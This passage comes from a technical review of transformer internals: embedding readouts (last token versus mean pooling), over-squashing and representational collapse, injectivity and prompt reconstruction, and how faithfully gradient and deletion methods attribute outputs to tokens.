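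A longer prompt gives a similar result. With 2,048 tokens, 24 layers, uniform attention and a mixing weight of 0.1, averaging raises the shares of roughly the first 15 per cent of the tokens and lowers the rest. The middle token's share falls from $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, and the last token's falls from 0.08 to $4 \times 10^{-5}$.

Averaging looks much better if attention strongly favours nearby tokens. In the extreme case where every position attends only to itself, $y_n$ depends only on the last token, while $\bar{y}$ gives every token a share of $1/n$. The theorem does not determine which case a trained model resembles, and Ding and colleagues did not estimate $A$ for the models they tested.

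Even if $A$ were known, comparing two upper bounds would not show which sensitivity is larger. Suppose a small change to one token moves half the final states, including the last, in one direction and the other half equally far in the opposite direction. The average then stays the same even though the last state moves. The length of the embedding also matters, because most systems compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. Final states that point in different directions have a short average, and a movement of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one.

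*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how much the output can change when the whole input changes slightly at once. The bound for the average is $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the bound for the last token, so for 2,048 tokens it is about 1/45 as large. This fits the theorem of Ding and colleagues, since $n$ tokens with a share of $1/n$ each give a combined limit of $1/\sqrt{n}$. But Ennadir and colleagues recommend averaging for tasks that depend on the whole text because it makes the output less sensitive, while Ding and colleagues recommend it because it keeps the output sensitive to each token. We can't tell from a bound on sensitivity which of these a retrieval system needs.

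### Tests on untuned models

Ding and colleagues tested the readouts on general language models that had no fine-tuning for embeddings. They measured performance and no Jacobians. On seven retrieval collections and three models, averaging beat the last token in all 21 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. These are some of the scores on NDCG@10, which grades the ranking of the top ten results out of 100:

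| Model | ArguAna, mean | ArguAna, last | SciFact, mean | SciFact, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.66 | 10.66 | 42.10 | 0.35 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.70 | 11.89 | 49.13 | 17.55 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 34.11 | 8.80 | 27.16 | 0.01 |

They also joined sentence pairs with similar human similarity ratings to make longer inputs. As the inputs grew, similarity scores from the last token deteriorated sharply, while those from the average deteriorated less. Over-squashing would produce this pattern, but so would a last state that mostly describes the final sentence because that is what helps predict the next word.

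A prompt can make the last state more useful. PromptEOL wraps the text in a phrase such as "This sentence: … means in one word:" and reads the state at the end, where the model is about to sum up the whole text in one word. In the test with joined sentences, PromptEOL reduced the deterioration but still did worse than averaging.

The LongEmbed benchmark has documents that average between about 5,600 and 50,000 words. Averaged over its four tasks, the NDCG@10 scores at two context lengths were:

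| Method | Mistral-7B, 512 tokens | Mistral-7B, 8,192 | Gemma2-9B, 512 | Gemma2-9B, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 16.6 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 34.5 |
| PromptEOL | 5.2 | 6.9 | 22.5 | 18.5 |
| Hierarchical Token Prepending | 19.3 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 35.7 |

The Gemma results are the paper's best evidence that reading the last token works poorly on long texts. The longer context raised the score for averaging by 10 points and lowered PromptEOL's by 4. But the two methods used different prompts, and the benchmark results don't include reading the last token without PromptEOL. Scores also fell for an older method that copies the last state to the front of the text between layers. Even with averaging, its score on Gemma dropped from 24.5 to 18.5.

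Ding and colleagues' Hierarchical Token Prepending places a placeholder before each sentence and a block of placeholders at the start of the text. In early layers, it copies the state at the end of each sentence into these placeholders, so that earlier positions can read summaries of later text. It then averages the states from the second- or third-to-last layer. The theorem doesn't cover this method, because copying sends information backwards, so $A$ is no longer lower-triangular. The method's advantage over plain averaging must come from the copying or the choice of layer, since both use the same readout. When Ding and colleagues added the placeholders to NV-Embed-v2, a fine-tuned embedding model, and kept its existing readout, the SciFact score rose from 80.92 to 82.52.

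Averaging also has a weakness under causal attention, because a state halfway through a text contains nothing from the second half. One remedy is to repeat the text and average only the states from the second copy, whose tokens can attend to the whole first copy. Another of their experiments tested this method on four sentence-similarity tasks. The average score fell from 68.00 to 54.25 when they blocked attention from the second copy to the first.

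In some tests, a prompted last token did better than an average. On sentence similarity with Mistral-7B, PromptEOL scored 67.89 and Hierarchical Token Prepending 53.64, a gap that Ding and colleagues attribute to the short inputs. With Gemma2-9B, PromptEOL combined with the older copying method beat plain averaging on five of the seven retrieval collections, including HotpotQA, where it scored 26.17 compared with 13.36. In *ReverseEOL* (2026), which tested untuned models given a one-word prompt, the last token beat both a plain and a weighted average on two sets of benchmarks.

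### What the last state learns to do

Language models are trained to predict the next token, which does not require the last state to summarise the text. If a document ends with a full stop, the state there is mainly used to predict how the next sentence might begin. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes this mismatch and lists prompting, fine-tuning and reading an earlier layer as ways to address it. The mismatch could explain a SciFact score near zero even if the last state has lost no sensitivity to the input tokens.

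Ennadir and colleagues compared the readouts on different tasks with the same pretrained models. With Llama3-8B, classifiers that sorted banking queries by intent were 45.1 per cent accurate using the last token and 87.6 per cent using the average. For next-word prediction, the correct word was among the top ten 90.6 per cent of the time with the last token and 56.0 per cent with the average. They also let Mistral-7B learn a weight for each position. The weights were nearly equal for text classification but concentrated on the final token for next-word prediction. The best readout therefore depends on the task, which one would not predict by ranking the readouts on over-squashing alone.

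Switching the readout after training can also hurt a model that doesn't use causal attention. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) trained embedding models with mean pooling and bidirectional attention. When they switched the trained 1-billion-parameter English models to last-token readout, performance fell, even for the model that had used bidirectional attention from the start of its training. Because that model never used causal attention, its drop must have another cause, possibly the mismatch between training and readout.

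The choice between two neighbouring positions can also make a large difference. *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026) compares readouts for a search system. The top result was correct 3.0 per cent of the time with the last word of the text, 2.1 per cent with the average, and 18.1 per cent with an end-of-sequence token placed after the text. With uniform attention, each earlier token has almost the same share at neighbouring positions late in a long text, so the bound gives little reason to expect a sixfold difference. But in the untuned models tested in *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025), an added end-of-sequence token consistently did worse than the ordinary last token.

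### Readouts in trained embedding models

Many models trained to read from the last position do well, which suggests that over-squashing does not make it a poor place to read from. The Qwen3 Embedding models, for example, keep causal attention and read the last token. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) reports an English benchmark score of 75.2 for the 8-billion-parameter version, compared with 73.3 for a Gemini embedding model.

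Training the same base model with each readout gives a fairer comparison. *M3DR* (2025) does this for a document search model based on Gemma 3, and *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) does it for classifiers based on Llama-3.2-3B. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, Rastogi and Saravia (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to answer multiple-choice questions about a text by comparing a vector for the question with one for each option. They formed each vector either from the last token of the question or option or from the average of its tokens.

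| Source | Task and measure | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M3DR* | Document search, NDCG@5 | 49.3 | 35.9 |
| *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* | One label per text, F1 | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* | Several labels per text, F1 | 0.866 | 0.851 |
| Rastogi and Saravia | Questions from familiar sources, accuracy | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Rastogi and Saravia | Questions from new sources, accuracy | 78.0% | 76.8% |

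With training, the large advantage of averaging disappears, and in document search the last token does better. The questions and options in the last two rows are short, so those results are weak evidence about long documents. The better choice also depends on the training method. *Text2Token* (2025) reports that its own method works better with the last token, while LLM2Vec, an earlier method that makes attention bidirectional, works better with averaging. Tang and Yang (2024) left averaging out when they compared designs on the same data in *Pooling And Attention*, partly because earlier work had found that it favours early tokens in causal models. The bound also predicts a shift toward early tokens.

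The evidence for averaging is stronger on long inputs. Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *LMK > CLS*, trained bidirectional encoders to produce embeddings from either the average of all positions or a single special token at the start. Averaging was consistently worse on short texts but worked well on texts longer than those in training. The special token's attention was concentrated near the start of the document, and training on longer texts reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Each model used the readout it was trained with, so switching readouts after training can't explain the result. A causal model that reads the last token could have the opposite bias, and *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites evidence that such embeddings depend heavily on the end of the text. But Doshi and colleagues measured attention weights in the final layer, not the sensitivity of the embedding to each input token.

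### An experiment that would isolate sensitivity

To test whether low sensitivity causes the failures, one could fine-tune the same causal model twice on the same data and prompts, once with each readout. The test documents would be long, with a single relevant sentence placed at different positions. At each position, one would measure how often the search finds the document and how sensitive the embedding's direction is to that sentence. If low sensitivity is the cause, retrieval should fail most often where sensitivity is lowest, with either readout.

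That would still be only a correlation. The next step would be to change the sensitivity while keeping the readout fixed, for example by rescaling the output of every attention layer, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did. If sensitivity is the cause, retrieval should improve for sentences in the part of the document that gains sensitivity and worsen for those in the part that loses it. General damage to the model would more likely lower scores at every position.

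## Does low sensitivity mean that information has been lost?

When changing a token hardly changes the final state, how much information the state contains about that token depends mainly on numerical precision, because rounding can erase a small difference that exact arithmetic would preserve.

### Representational collapse

The main argument that information is actually lost comes from a theorem by Barbero and colleagues (2024). If two prompts are identical except that the second repeats the last token once more, the final states at their last positions become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. Barbero and colleagues call this representational collapse.

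The proof compares the last positions of the two prompts layer by layer. Both hold the same token, so the residual connection adds no difference between them. Attention averages over almost the same states in both prompts. As the prompts get longer, the extra token's weight shrinks towards zero because softmax divides the total weight among more positions, and the other weights also change less and less. The two positions therefore have nearly the same state after the first layer, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

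The theorem assumes that states stay bounded and that positional information fades with distance, so that moving a distant token one step further away hardly changes its attention score. RoPE does not meet the second condition, because each extra step rotates queries and keys by the same angle at any distance. Barbero and colleagues show why this condition matters with an example in which the scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one prompt and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other. The absolute differences between the attention weights then add up to 0.92 at every length.

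For a string of identical tokens, the collapse is easy to calculate. Suppose the last position attends equally to a start marker and $n$ ones. The ones' share of the attention is $n/(n+1)$, and another one raises it by

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

which is about 0.0004 for $n = 50$. The difference is never zero, but bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format for language models, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Its numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. Both 18/19 and 19/20 round to 243/256, so a coordinate that stores the ones' share can't distinguish 18 ones from 19.

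A coordinate that stores the marker's share, $1/(n+1)$, distinguishes counts much better, because floating-point numbers are more closely spaced near zero. The first two counts that round to the same value are 189 and 190. Whether the information survives at a given precision therefore depends on how the model stores it.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the 1s in a string, then adding another 1. At about 50 digits, the largest difference between the final-layer states for the two strings was close to machine precision. With varied digits, the difference shrank more slowly. In a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the states well apart. These measurements show that the states become very close, but not that they become identical. Machine precision is relative to the size of a number, so a difference too small to register in a coordinate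 of size 1 may still register in one of size 0.01.

Collapse also differs from over-squashing, which concerns a derivative at one prompt. Collapse concerns the distance between the outputs of two whole prompts. Here the prompts have different lengths, and no small change to the input turns 50 tokens into 51. Even when one token replaces another, low sensitivity to the original token doesn't guarantee that the output will change little, as saturated attention shows.

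### Replacing one token in a long prompt

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved a bound on such replacements. If one token other than the last changes in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the output of an $L$-layer transformer moves by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $C$ depends only on the model. The proof lets attention weights change, and it needs no fading positional information because every token stays in its place. It relies on bounded states and scores, which limit every attention weight at position $j$ to a constant divided by $j$. Each layer after the first contributes another factor of $\ln n$. With uniform attention the bound is tight up to a constant.

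For deep models, the expression starts to fall only at extreme prompt lengths. It rises until $\ln n = L - 1$, which is about 10 billion tokens for 24 layers, so it gives no reason to expect a 24-layer model to lose a token in a prompt of 2,048 tokens.

Low sensitivity still has consequences at infinite precision, however, when input length is unbounded. Qiao and colleagues show that no fixed transformer can do arithmetic on expressions of every length while keeping a guaranteed gap between the logits of the right token and the runner-up. Even if any gap is enough, a trained transformer fails with probability one if training produces a continuous distribution of parameters and the model can write its intermediate steps in only a limited number of ways. The output layer adds a fixed bias to each logit. As the logit differences between answers shrink, the biases must fall within an ever narrower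 interval to separate the answers, and training almost surely misses it. The difference between the inputs still exists, and a decoder built for one particular length could use it, but the model's output layer can't do so at every length.

### Copying and counting in Gemini 1.5

Barbero and colleagues wanted to explain failures they had seen in Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model. They asked it for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. Once the string reached about 300 digits, Gemini began to answer "one". It was much better at returning a zero from the start of the string. It also did better when the string alternated ones and zeros, or when the prompt hinted that the digit was "not necessarily a 1".

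The hint could have raised Gemini's score by making the model more likely to answer "zero", which was the right answer whether it had to return the first digit or the last. So although the hint contains no information about the string, its success doesn't establish that the model still represented the zero and had failed to use it.

The counting tasks were to add up a series of ones, count the ones in a string of ones or of mixed digits, and count how often a word appeared in a sentence. Gemini's errors grew quickly as the sequences got longer, even when it worked step by step. Its most common answer by far was 100, which Barbero and colleagues take as a sign that it was estimating. Collapse could produce such errors, because identical final states force identical predictions, but it was measured in Gemma rather than Gemini.

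More recently, Qiao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.5-Air on a related task, arithmetic, using 1,300 expressions with up to 30 operations. Each model worked either in a single response or as an agent that did one operation at a time and wrote the result back into the expression. At 30 operations, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate. This is weak evidence of lost information, because such expressions are short and there are many chances to make an ordinary mistake in 30 operations.

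### When a small difference disappears

Multiplying every coordinate of the final state by 0.001 makes every sensitivity a thousand times smaller, but it loses no information in exact arithmetic, just as dividing the matrix $5I$ by 1,000 loses none. Floating-point rounding makes almost no difference, because the spacing between floating-point numbers shrinks along with the numbers. Information is lost only if the signal shrinks relative to something that stays the same size.

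Take two equally likely tokens that produce the values 0 and 1 in one coordinate, or 0 and 0.001 after scaling. Then add normally distributed noise. The best possible guess about which token was present is correct this often:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Original values | Scaled values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 69% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 52% |

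If the noise enters before the scaling, it shrinks along with the signal, and the scaling loses no information. A sensitivity is therefore meaningless as a measure of information unless one states what the noise is and where it enters. *Oversquashing in GNNs through the lens of information contraction and graph expansion* (Banerjee, Karhadkar and colleagues, 2022) did this for graph networks by treating over-squashing as the loss of a signal in a noisy computation.

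A language model's forward pass normally adds no random noise, but it does round its results. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so adding a signal of 0.001 to a coordinate that is exactly 1 gives 1 again, and the signal is lost.

A small change is more likely to survive rounding in a whole state than in a single coordinate. If 896 coordinates have values spread evenly between 1 and 2, and each increases by 0.001, each has about a 13 per cent chance of crossing a rounding boundary. About 115 of them therefore change, and the two rounded states are easy to tell apart. The signal is likely to disappear only if it shrinks to about 0.00001 per coordinate, where on average one coordinate would change.

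von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, gives a condition that guarantees survival. Let $m$ be the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in a finite set. All the states stay distinct if no state moves by as much as $m/2$. For rounding, it is enough that the step is smaller than $m/\sqrt{d}$. The example has $m = 0.03$, so the guarantee requires a step below 0.001. The states survive a step nearly eight times as large because the condition covers the worst case, in which rounding moves the two states towards each other in every coordinate.

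### Different prompts, different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformers lose no information. They prove that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer is injective, meaning that different prompts up to a fixed length give different final states at the last position.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, random initial parameters drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps. It also assumes that the network's components are analytic, a strong form of smoothness that holds for GELU but not ReLU. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is then an analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw almost surely misses. A single choice of parameters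 that gives the two prompts different final states rules out the first case. Gradient descent doesn't undo this, because at almost every point in parameter space, a step does not collapse the surrounding region into a set of measure zero.

Models that use only RoPE are an exception, because the proof separates prompts of different lengths by the positional embeddings added to the input, and RoPE adds none. Without a start marker, the prompts "1" and "1 1" produce the same final state whatever the parameters, because attention averages identical vectors. A start marker removes this collision. Von Strauss states the theorem in a form that allows for such cases: either some pair of prompts produces the same final state for every setting of the parameters, or almost every setting gives all prompts different final states.

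This result is compatible with the collapse theorem. Injectivity guarantees that the distance between two states isn't zero, but not that it exceeds any particular size. Collapse means that the distance approaches zero as prompts grow without limit. In the example with $n$ ones, the difference $1/((n+1)(n+2))$ is positive for every $n$ and approaches zero as $n$ grows.

With finite precision, however, a model cannot be injective over all possible prompts. A final state of Qwen2-0.5B in a 16-bit format has 896 × 16 = 14,336 bits. A token from its vocabulary of about 152,000 can carry 17.2 bits. From 833 tokens onwards, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and the calculation does not show that any two real documents share a state. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar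 distinction between arbitrary inputs, for which language models are not invertible, and realistic inputs, for which they are.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' states was 0.62, far above their collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared 343 billion pairs. That is ten times the number of token pairs in Gemma 3's vocabulary, so the two sequences in each pair evidently shared a prompt and differed only in the last token.

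Neither test covers the pairs most likely to collapse. Two random documents differ almost everywhere, and the residual connection carries a difference in the last token straight to the output. A harder test would use long, repetitive prompts that differ in one early token or in the number of repetitions.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after reducing the precision of the models' weights either. Von Strauss rounded the states, which tests more directly whether information is lost. Among prompts taken from up to 100,000 texts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no collisions when its states were rounded to 8 bits, but 1,713 pairs collided at 4 bits, mostly in deep layers. The largest value in each layer set the rounding step, so a few outliers may have made the rounding unusually coarse.

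von Strauss also reports that the distance between states per differing token shrinks as prompts get longer. But the pairs were randomly chosen texts, which differ at nearly every position. Doubling the length therefore roughly doubles the number of differing tokens, and the ratio falls even if the states stay equally far apart. It does not show what happens when one token changes.

### Recovering the prompt

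Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructs a prompt from the states at every position in one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then does the same for each later token. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. From GPT-2 Small's states, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. It was equally accurate on 10-token prompts with 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

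SIPIT reads each token from the state at its own position, so it doesn't show that the last state contains the first token in a usable form. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

Earlier studies give more direct evidence. Morris and others (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the next-token probabilities, which depend only on $y_n$. Nazir and others (2025) used a sequence of such outputs and reproduced the exact prompt more often. Both methods are approximate, but they can work only if information about earlier tokens reaches the output. Some of their success may also come from language patterns the second model has learned, since a model that recovers "the United States of" can guess the next word. The SIPIT test on GPT-2 ruled out such guessing for a tenth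 of its prompts, which were random token sequences.

### The dispute in graph learning

Researchers who study graph neural networks have a similar disagreement. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026), a survey, still defines over-squashing as a rapid decay of Jacobian sensitivity with distance. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, want to drop the term because it covers two problems, a narrow passage in the graph and the growing number of messages that a node has to combine.

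They point out that low sensitivity does not imply a bottleneck. In a square grid, many routes connect opposite corners, yet the sensitivity between them falls as the number of layers grows. They also cite a method that lowers sensitivity and improves performance by filtering out messages. Conversely, *Position* reports that reducing over-squashing did not consistently improve accuracy.

*Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) partly solves the scaling problem by using relative Jacobian norms, which do not change if every derivative shrinks by the same factor. Scale is also a problem in research on over-smoothing, a related effect in which the states of different nodes become too similar. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica note that doubling a network's weights raises a standard measure of the differences between nodes but leaves accuracy unchanged.

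A relative norm still can't show when information is lost for lack of space. In *gLSTM*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that this failure, saturated capacity, can occur separately from low sensitivity. In their test, a central node first receives a key and a value from each neighbour. It receives the key to look up only in the next step, so it must already have stored every pair. The test needs only two layers, which avoids the loss of sensitivity that comes with depth. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) describes another two-step task that gets harder as nodes are added, while the quantities in the standard Jacobian bounds stay constant.

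The last position of a transformer also receives messages from many tokens at once, but it often has an advantage over Blayney and colleagues' central node. If a question follows a document, the last position can attend to the document's states with the question already available, and retrieve only the information relevant to the question. A document embedding lacks this advantage because a search engine computes it before any query arrives.

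## Does high sensitivity mean that the model uses the token?

High sensitivity doesn't guarantee that the model uses a token, because the prediction could still be the same with a different token in its place.

The direction that a Jacobian block stretches most may be one that no change of token follows. Suppose that all the tokens in a vocabulary have the same first coordinate and differ only in the second, and that two positions in a prompt have the Jacobian blocks

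$$J_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 50 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_4 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

By the operator norm, the output is ten times as sensitive to position 3 as to position 4. But if the network is close to linear, replacing the token at position 3 with one whose second coordinate is 1 higher moves the output by 0.1, while the same change at position 4 moves it by 5. Real embeddings are less extreme. The 152,000 or so in Qwen2 almost certainly differ to some extent in all 896 dimensions, but they differ more in some directions than in others.

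The final state can also move a long way without changing the choice of next word. If the top word's logit is 8 ahead of the runner-up's, a change that cuts the lead to 6 lowers the top word's probability from 0.9997 to 0.9975 (counting only those two words). If the lead is 0.5, a change half that size makes the runner-up more likely than the top word.

The norm also does not show what kind of information reaches the output. Suppose that one coordinate of a token's state records whether the token is a number, another records which number it is, and the output changes at a rate of 10 with respect to the first and 0 with respect to the second. The sensitivity is 10, and the model may well use the token, for instance to predict that "per cent" comes next. But it would make the same prediction after 17 as after 94, so the high sensitivity is not evidence that the model could repeat the number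 later.

Applying the derivative to a realistic change, such as replacing token $a$ with token $b$, reduces the first two problems. The output then changes by about $J(b-a)$, which can be used to estimate how much one word's lead over another changes. But this estimate is still linear, and replacing a token is often too large a change for a linear estimate to be accurate. Many researchers therefore make a change and rerun the model to measure the effect.

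### Deleting, replacing, blocking and swapping

The simplest finite change is deletion. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, score each passage $s_i$ of a context $C$ by how much its removal lowers the log-probability of the model's response $R$ to a query $Q$:

$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

Deleting a passage shows how much the response depends on its presence, provided that the shortened text is still a normal input. Replacing a token shows only whether it matters that the token is this one rather than a particular alternative, so the result depends on which alternative is used.

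The earlier attention head gives a weight of 0.999 to a token with content 10 and 0.001 to one with content −10, so its output is 9.98. The derivative with respect to the first token's score is only 0.02. But deleting that token changes the output to −10, because the head can then attend only to the other one. Replacing it with a token that has the same key and a content of 9 gives an output of 8.98.

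Integrated gradients uses the derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the actual input to divide the resulting change in output among the tokens. For tanh at $x = 5$, where the slope is 0.00018, the attribution is 1.00 from a baseline of 0, 2.00 from a baseline of −5 and 0.0006 from a baseline of 4. The attribution also depends on the path. For the product $xy$, a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) attributes half the change to each input, while raising $x$ first and then $y$ attributes all of it to $y$. The method therefore assumes that the baseline is a sensible version of "no token" and that the model's behaviour at the points in between is relevant, even though those points correspond to no text.

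Researchers can also leave the tokens in place and block attention to them. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) do this in every layer and head in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, so no information from the tokens reaches later positions. This amounts to deleting the tokens without renumbering the rest of the prompt. Blocking only the direct connections to the last position tests only the direct route, since content can still arrive through other positions. In either case, softmax redistributes the blocked weight to the remaining tokens. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a start marker with content 0 and 0.2 to a token with content 5, its output is 1. Blocking the marker raises the output to 5, although the marker contributed no content.

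Activation patching uses two prompts, such as one about Paris and one about Rome. The researcher copies one internal vector from the Rome run into the Paris run and checks whether the answer changes. If the prompts differ only in the relevant respect, this tests whether that vector carries the difference that decides the answer. The researcher can also swap a token's key and value vectors separately, to distinguish the token's effect on where the head attends from its effect on what the head copies. In a saturated head like the one above, the results of patching differ from the gradient mainly for the key.

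All these methods take more computation than a gradient. The HotpotQA prompts in *AttriBoT* have 41 sentences on average, so scoring each sentence by deleting it takes about 41 extra forward passes, whereas one backward pass gives a gradient for every token.

### When deletion misleads

Masking or replacing a token may produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and we may learn little about the original text from the model's response. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results from masking a token are not comparable with results from replacing it.

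Deletion also misses redundant information. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two tokens that both have content 10. Deleting either one leaves the output at 10, so each appears useless, though the output depends entirely on the pair. The derivative with respect to each token's content is 0.5, which better reflects this dependence.

This can lead to wrong conclusions about where an answer came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses deletion scores to classify a passage as already known to the model if its share of the total effect is below average. If a document states an unfamiliar fact twice, this rule could classify both sentences as already known, even though the model had to read one of them.

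Removing several passages together exposes such cases. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel compared the effect of deleting a whole paragraph with the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences one at a time. The two correlated at 0.97 across HotpotQA paragraphs, so redundancy within paragraphs was probably not a large problem there. The test does not cover redundancy between paragraphs.

Other parts of the network can compensate for a change as well, as Kamath and colleagues suspected in the Aunt Sally prompt.

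One check is to compare methods with different faults. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their main tests, which set vectors to zero, may create unnatural inputs. They therefore compared their attribution method with activation patching on 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 prompts in which the model has to name the right person. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80. The rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads with a real effect but 0.39 among all heads, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

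### Do gradients predict the effect of real changes?

Jantsch and colleagues also tested how well several methods rank input tokens. They set the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measured the probability of the correct next token, then did the reverse and kept only the top-ranked tokens. A good ranking gives a low probability in the first case and a high one in the second. The table shows the difference between the two areas under the curve, so higher is better:

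| Method | Factual completion | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input × gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient did about as well as a random order. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding helped a lot on the questions about a paragraph, which makes sense because setting an embedding to zero changes it by exactly its own value. This made little difference on the other two tasks. The benefit was clearer for attention heads and MLP neurons. On factual completion, the gradient scored 27.34, while attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the actual change in a component's output, scored 81.39.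 The gradient lacks information about which change will happen, and this accounts for much of its weakness.

These numbers don't apply to every measure of sensitivity. There are several ways to reduce a gradient to one score per token, and none of the methods in the table uses the norm of the full Jacobian block. The test may also favour integrated gradients, because they often start from zero embeddings.

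The table is compatible with the results of Herasimchyk and colleagues, who also set embeddings to zero but found that the gradient and blank-out profiles were similar. They averaged over 1,000 prompts. Even if the gradient is largest at the wrong token in every prompt, the average profiles still match if the wrong tokens are near the start and end about as often as the right ones. A gradient profile can therefore show which positions a model generally relies on without identifying the tokens it used in any one prompt.

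Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested gradients on longer passages. They scored each source, either a token or a sentence, by summing the absolute values of the gradient's entries over it, and compared the scores with the effect of blocking attention to that source. They ran the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 400 examples from each of six datasets. Their own method, which learns how much weight to give each attention head, consistently predicted the effects better than the gradient did.

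The comparison isn't entirely even, because their method had learned from 32 random removals on each of 2,000 examples and the gradient had no such training. Their scoring also puts the gradient at a disadvantage on sentences, because it adds up the token scores and so favors long sentences. A 40-token sentence averaging 1 per token scores 40, while a 10-token sentence averaging 3 scores only 30. Since the score is never negative, it also can't show that removing a misleading sentence would make the response more likely.

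Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used the Frobenius norm of the gradient to find the passages whose deletion would most affect Llama 3.1 70B's answers to about 3,000 questions. Across three datasets, no available method, including the gradient norm, gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than their own shortcuts for estimating deletion effects. One shortcut is to measure the effects of deletion in a smaller model. On HotpotQA, deletion scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model.

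Gradients are better at predicting the effects of smaller interventions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Serrano and Smith in which gradients predicted the effect of setting a single attention weight to zero better than the weights themselves did.

Adding second derivatives may not help with larger changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that second-order methods remain informative where the gradient vanishes. Their example of a vanishing gradient is the function $\log(1 + e^z)$ at very negative $z$, but its second derivative vanishes there too. At $z = -10$, both derivatives are about 0.000045. Using both to predict the effect of raising $z$ by 15 gives an increase of 0.006, while the function rises by 5.0.

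Their main comparison is also hard to interpret. It subtracts the share of importance on an irrelevant passage from the share on the relevant one. With non-negative shares that sum to 1, no score can exceed 1, yet their method's published scores range from 4.25 to 5.10. The test compares the scores with labels from two language models, not with the effect of changing any token.

Rankings also have a weakness as a test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that they penalise methods that spread importance over many words, because a little noise can then change the order.

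### What the impossibility theorem covers

The main theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) is about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

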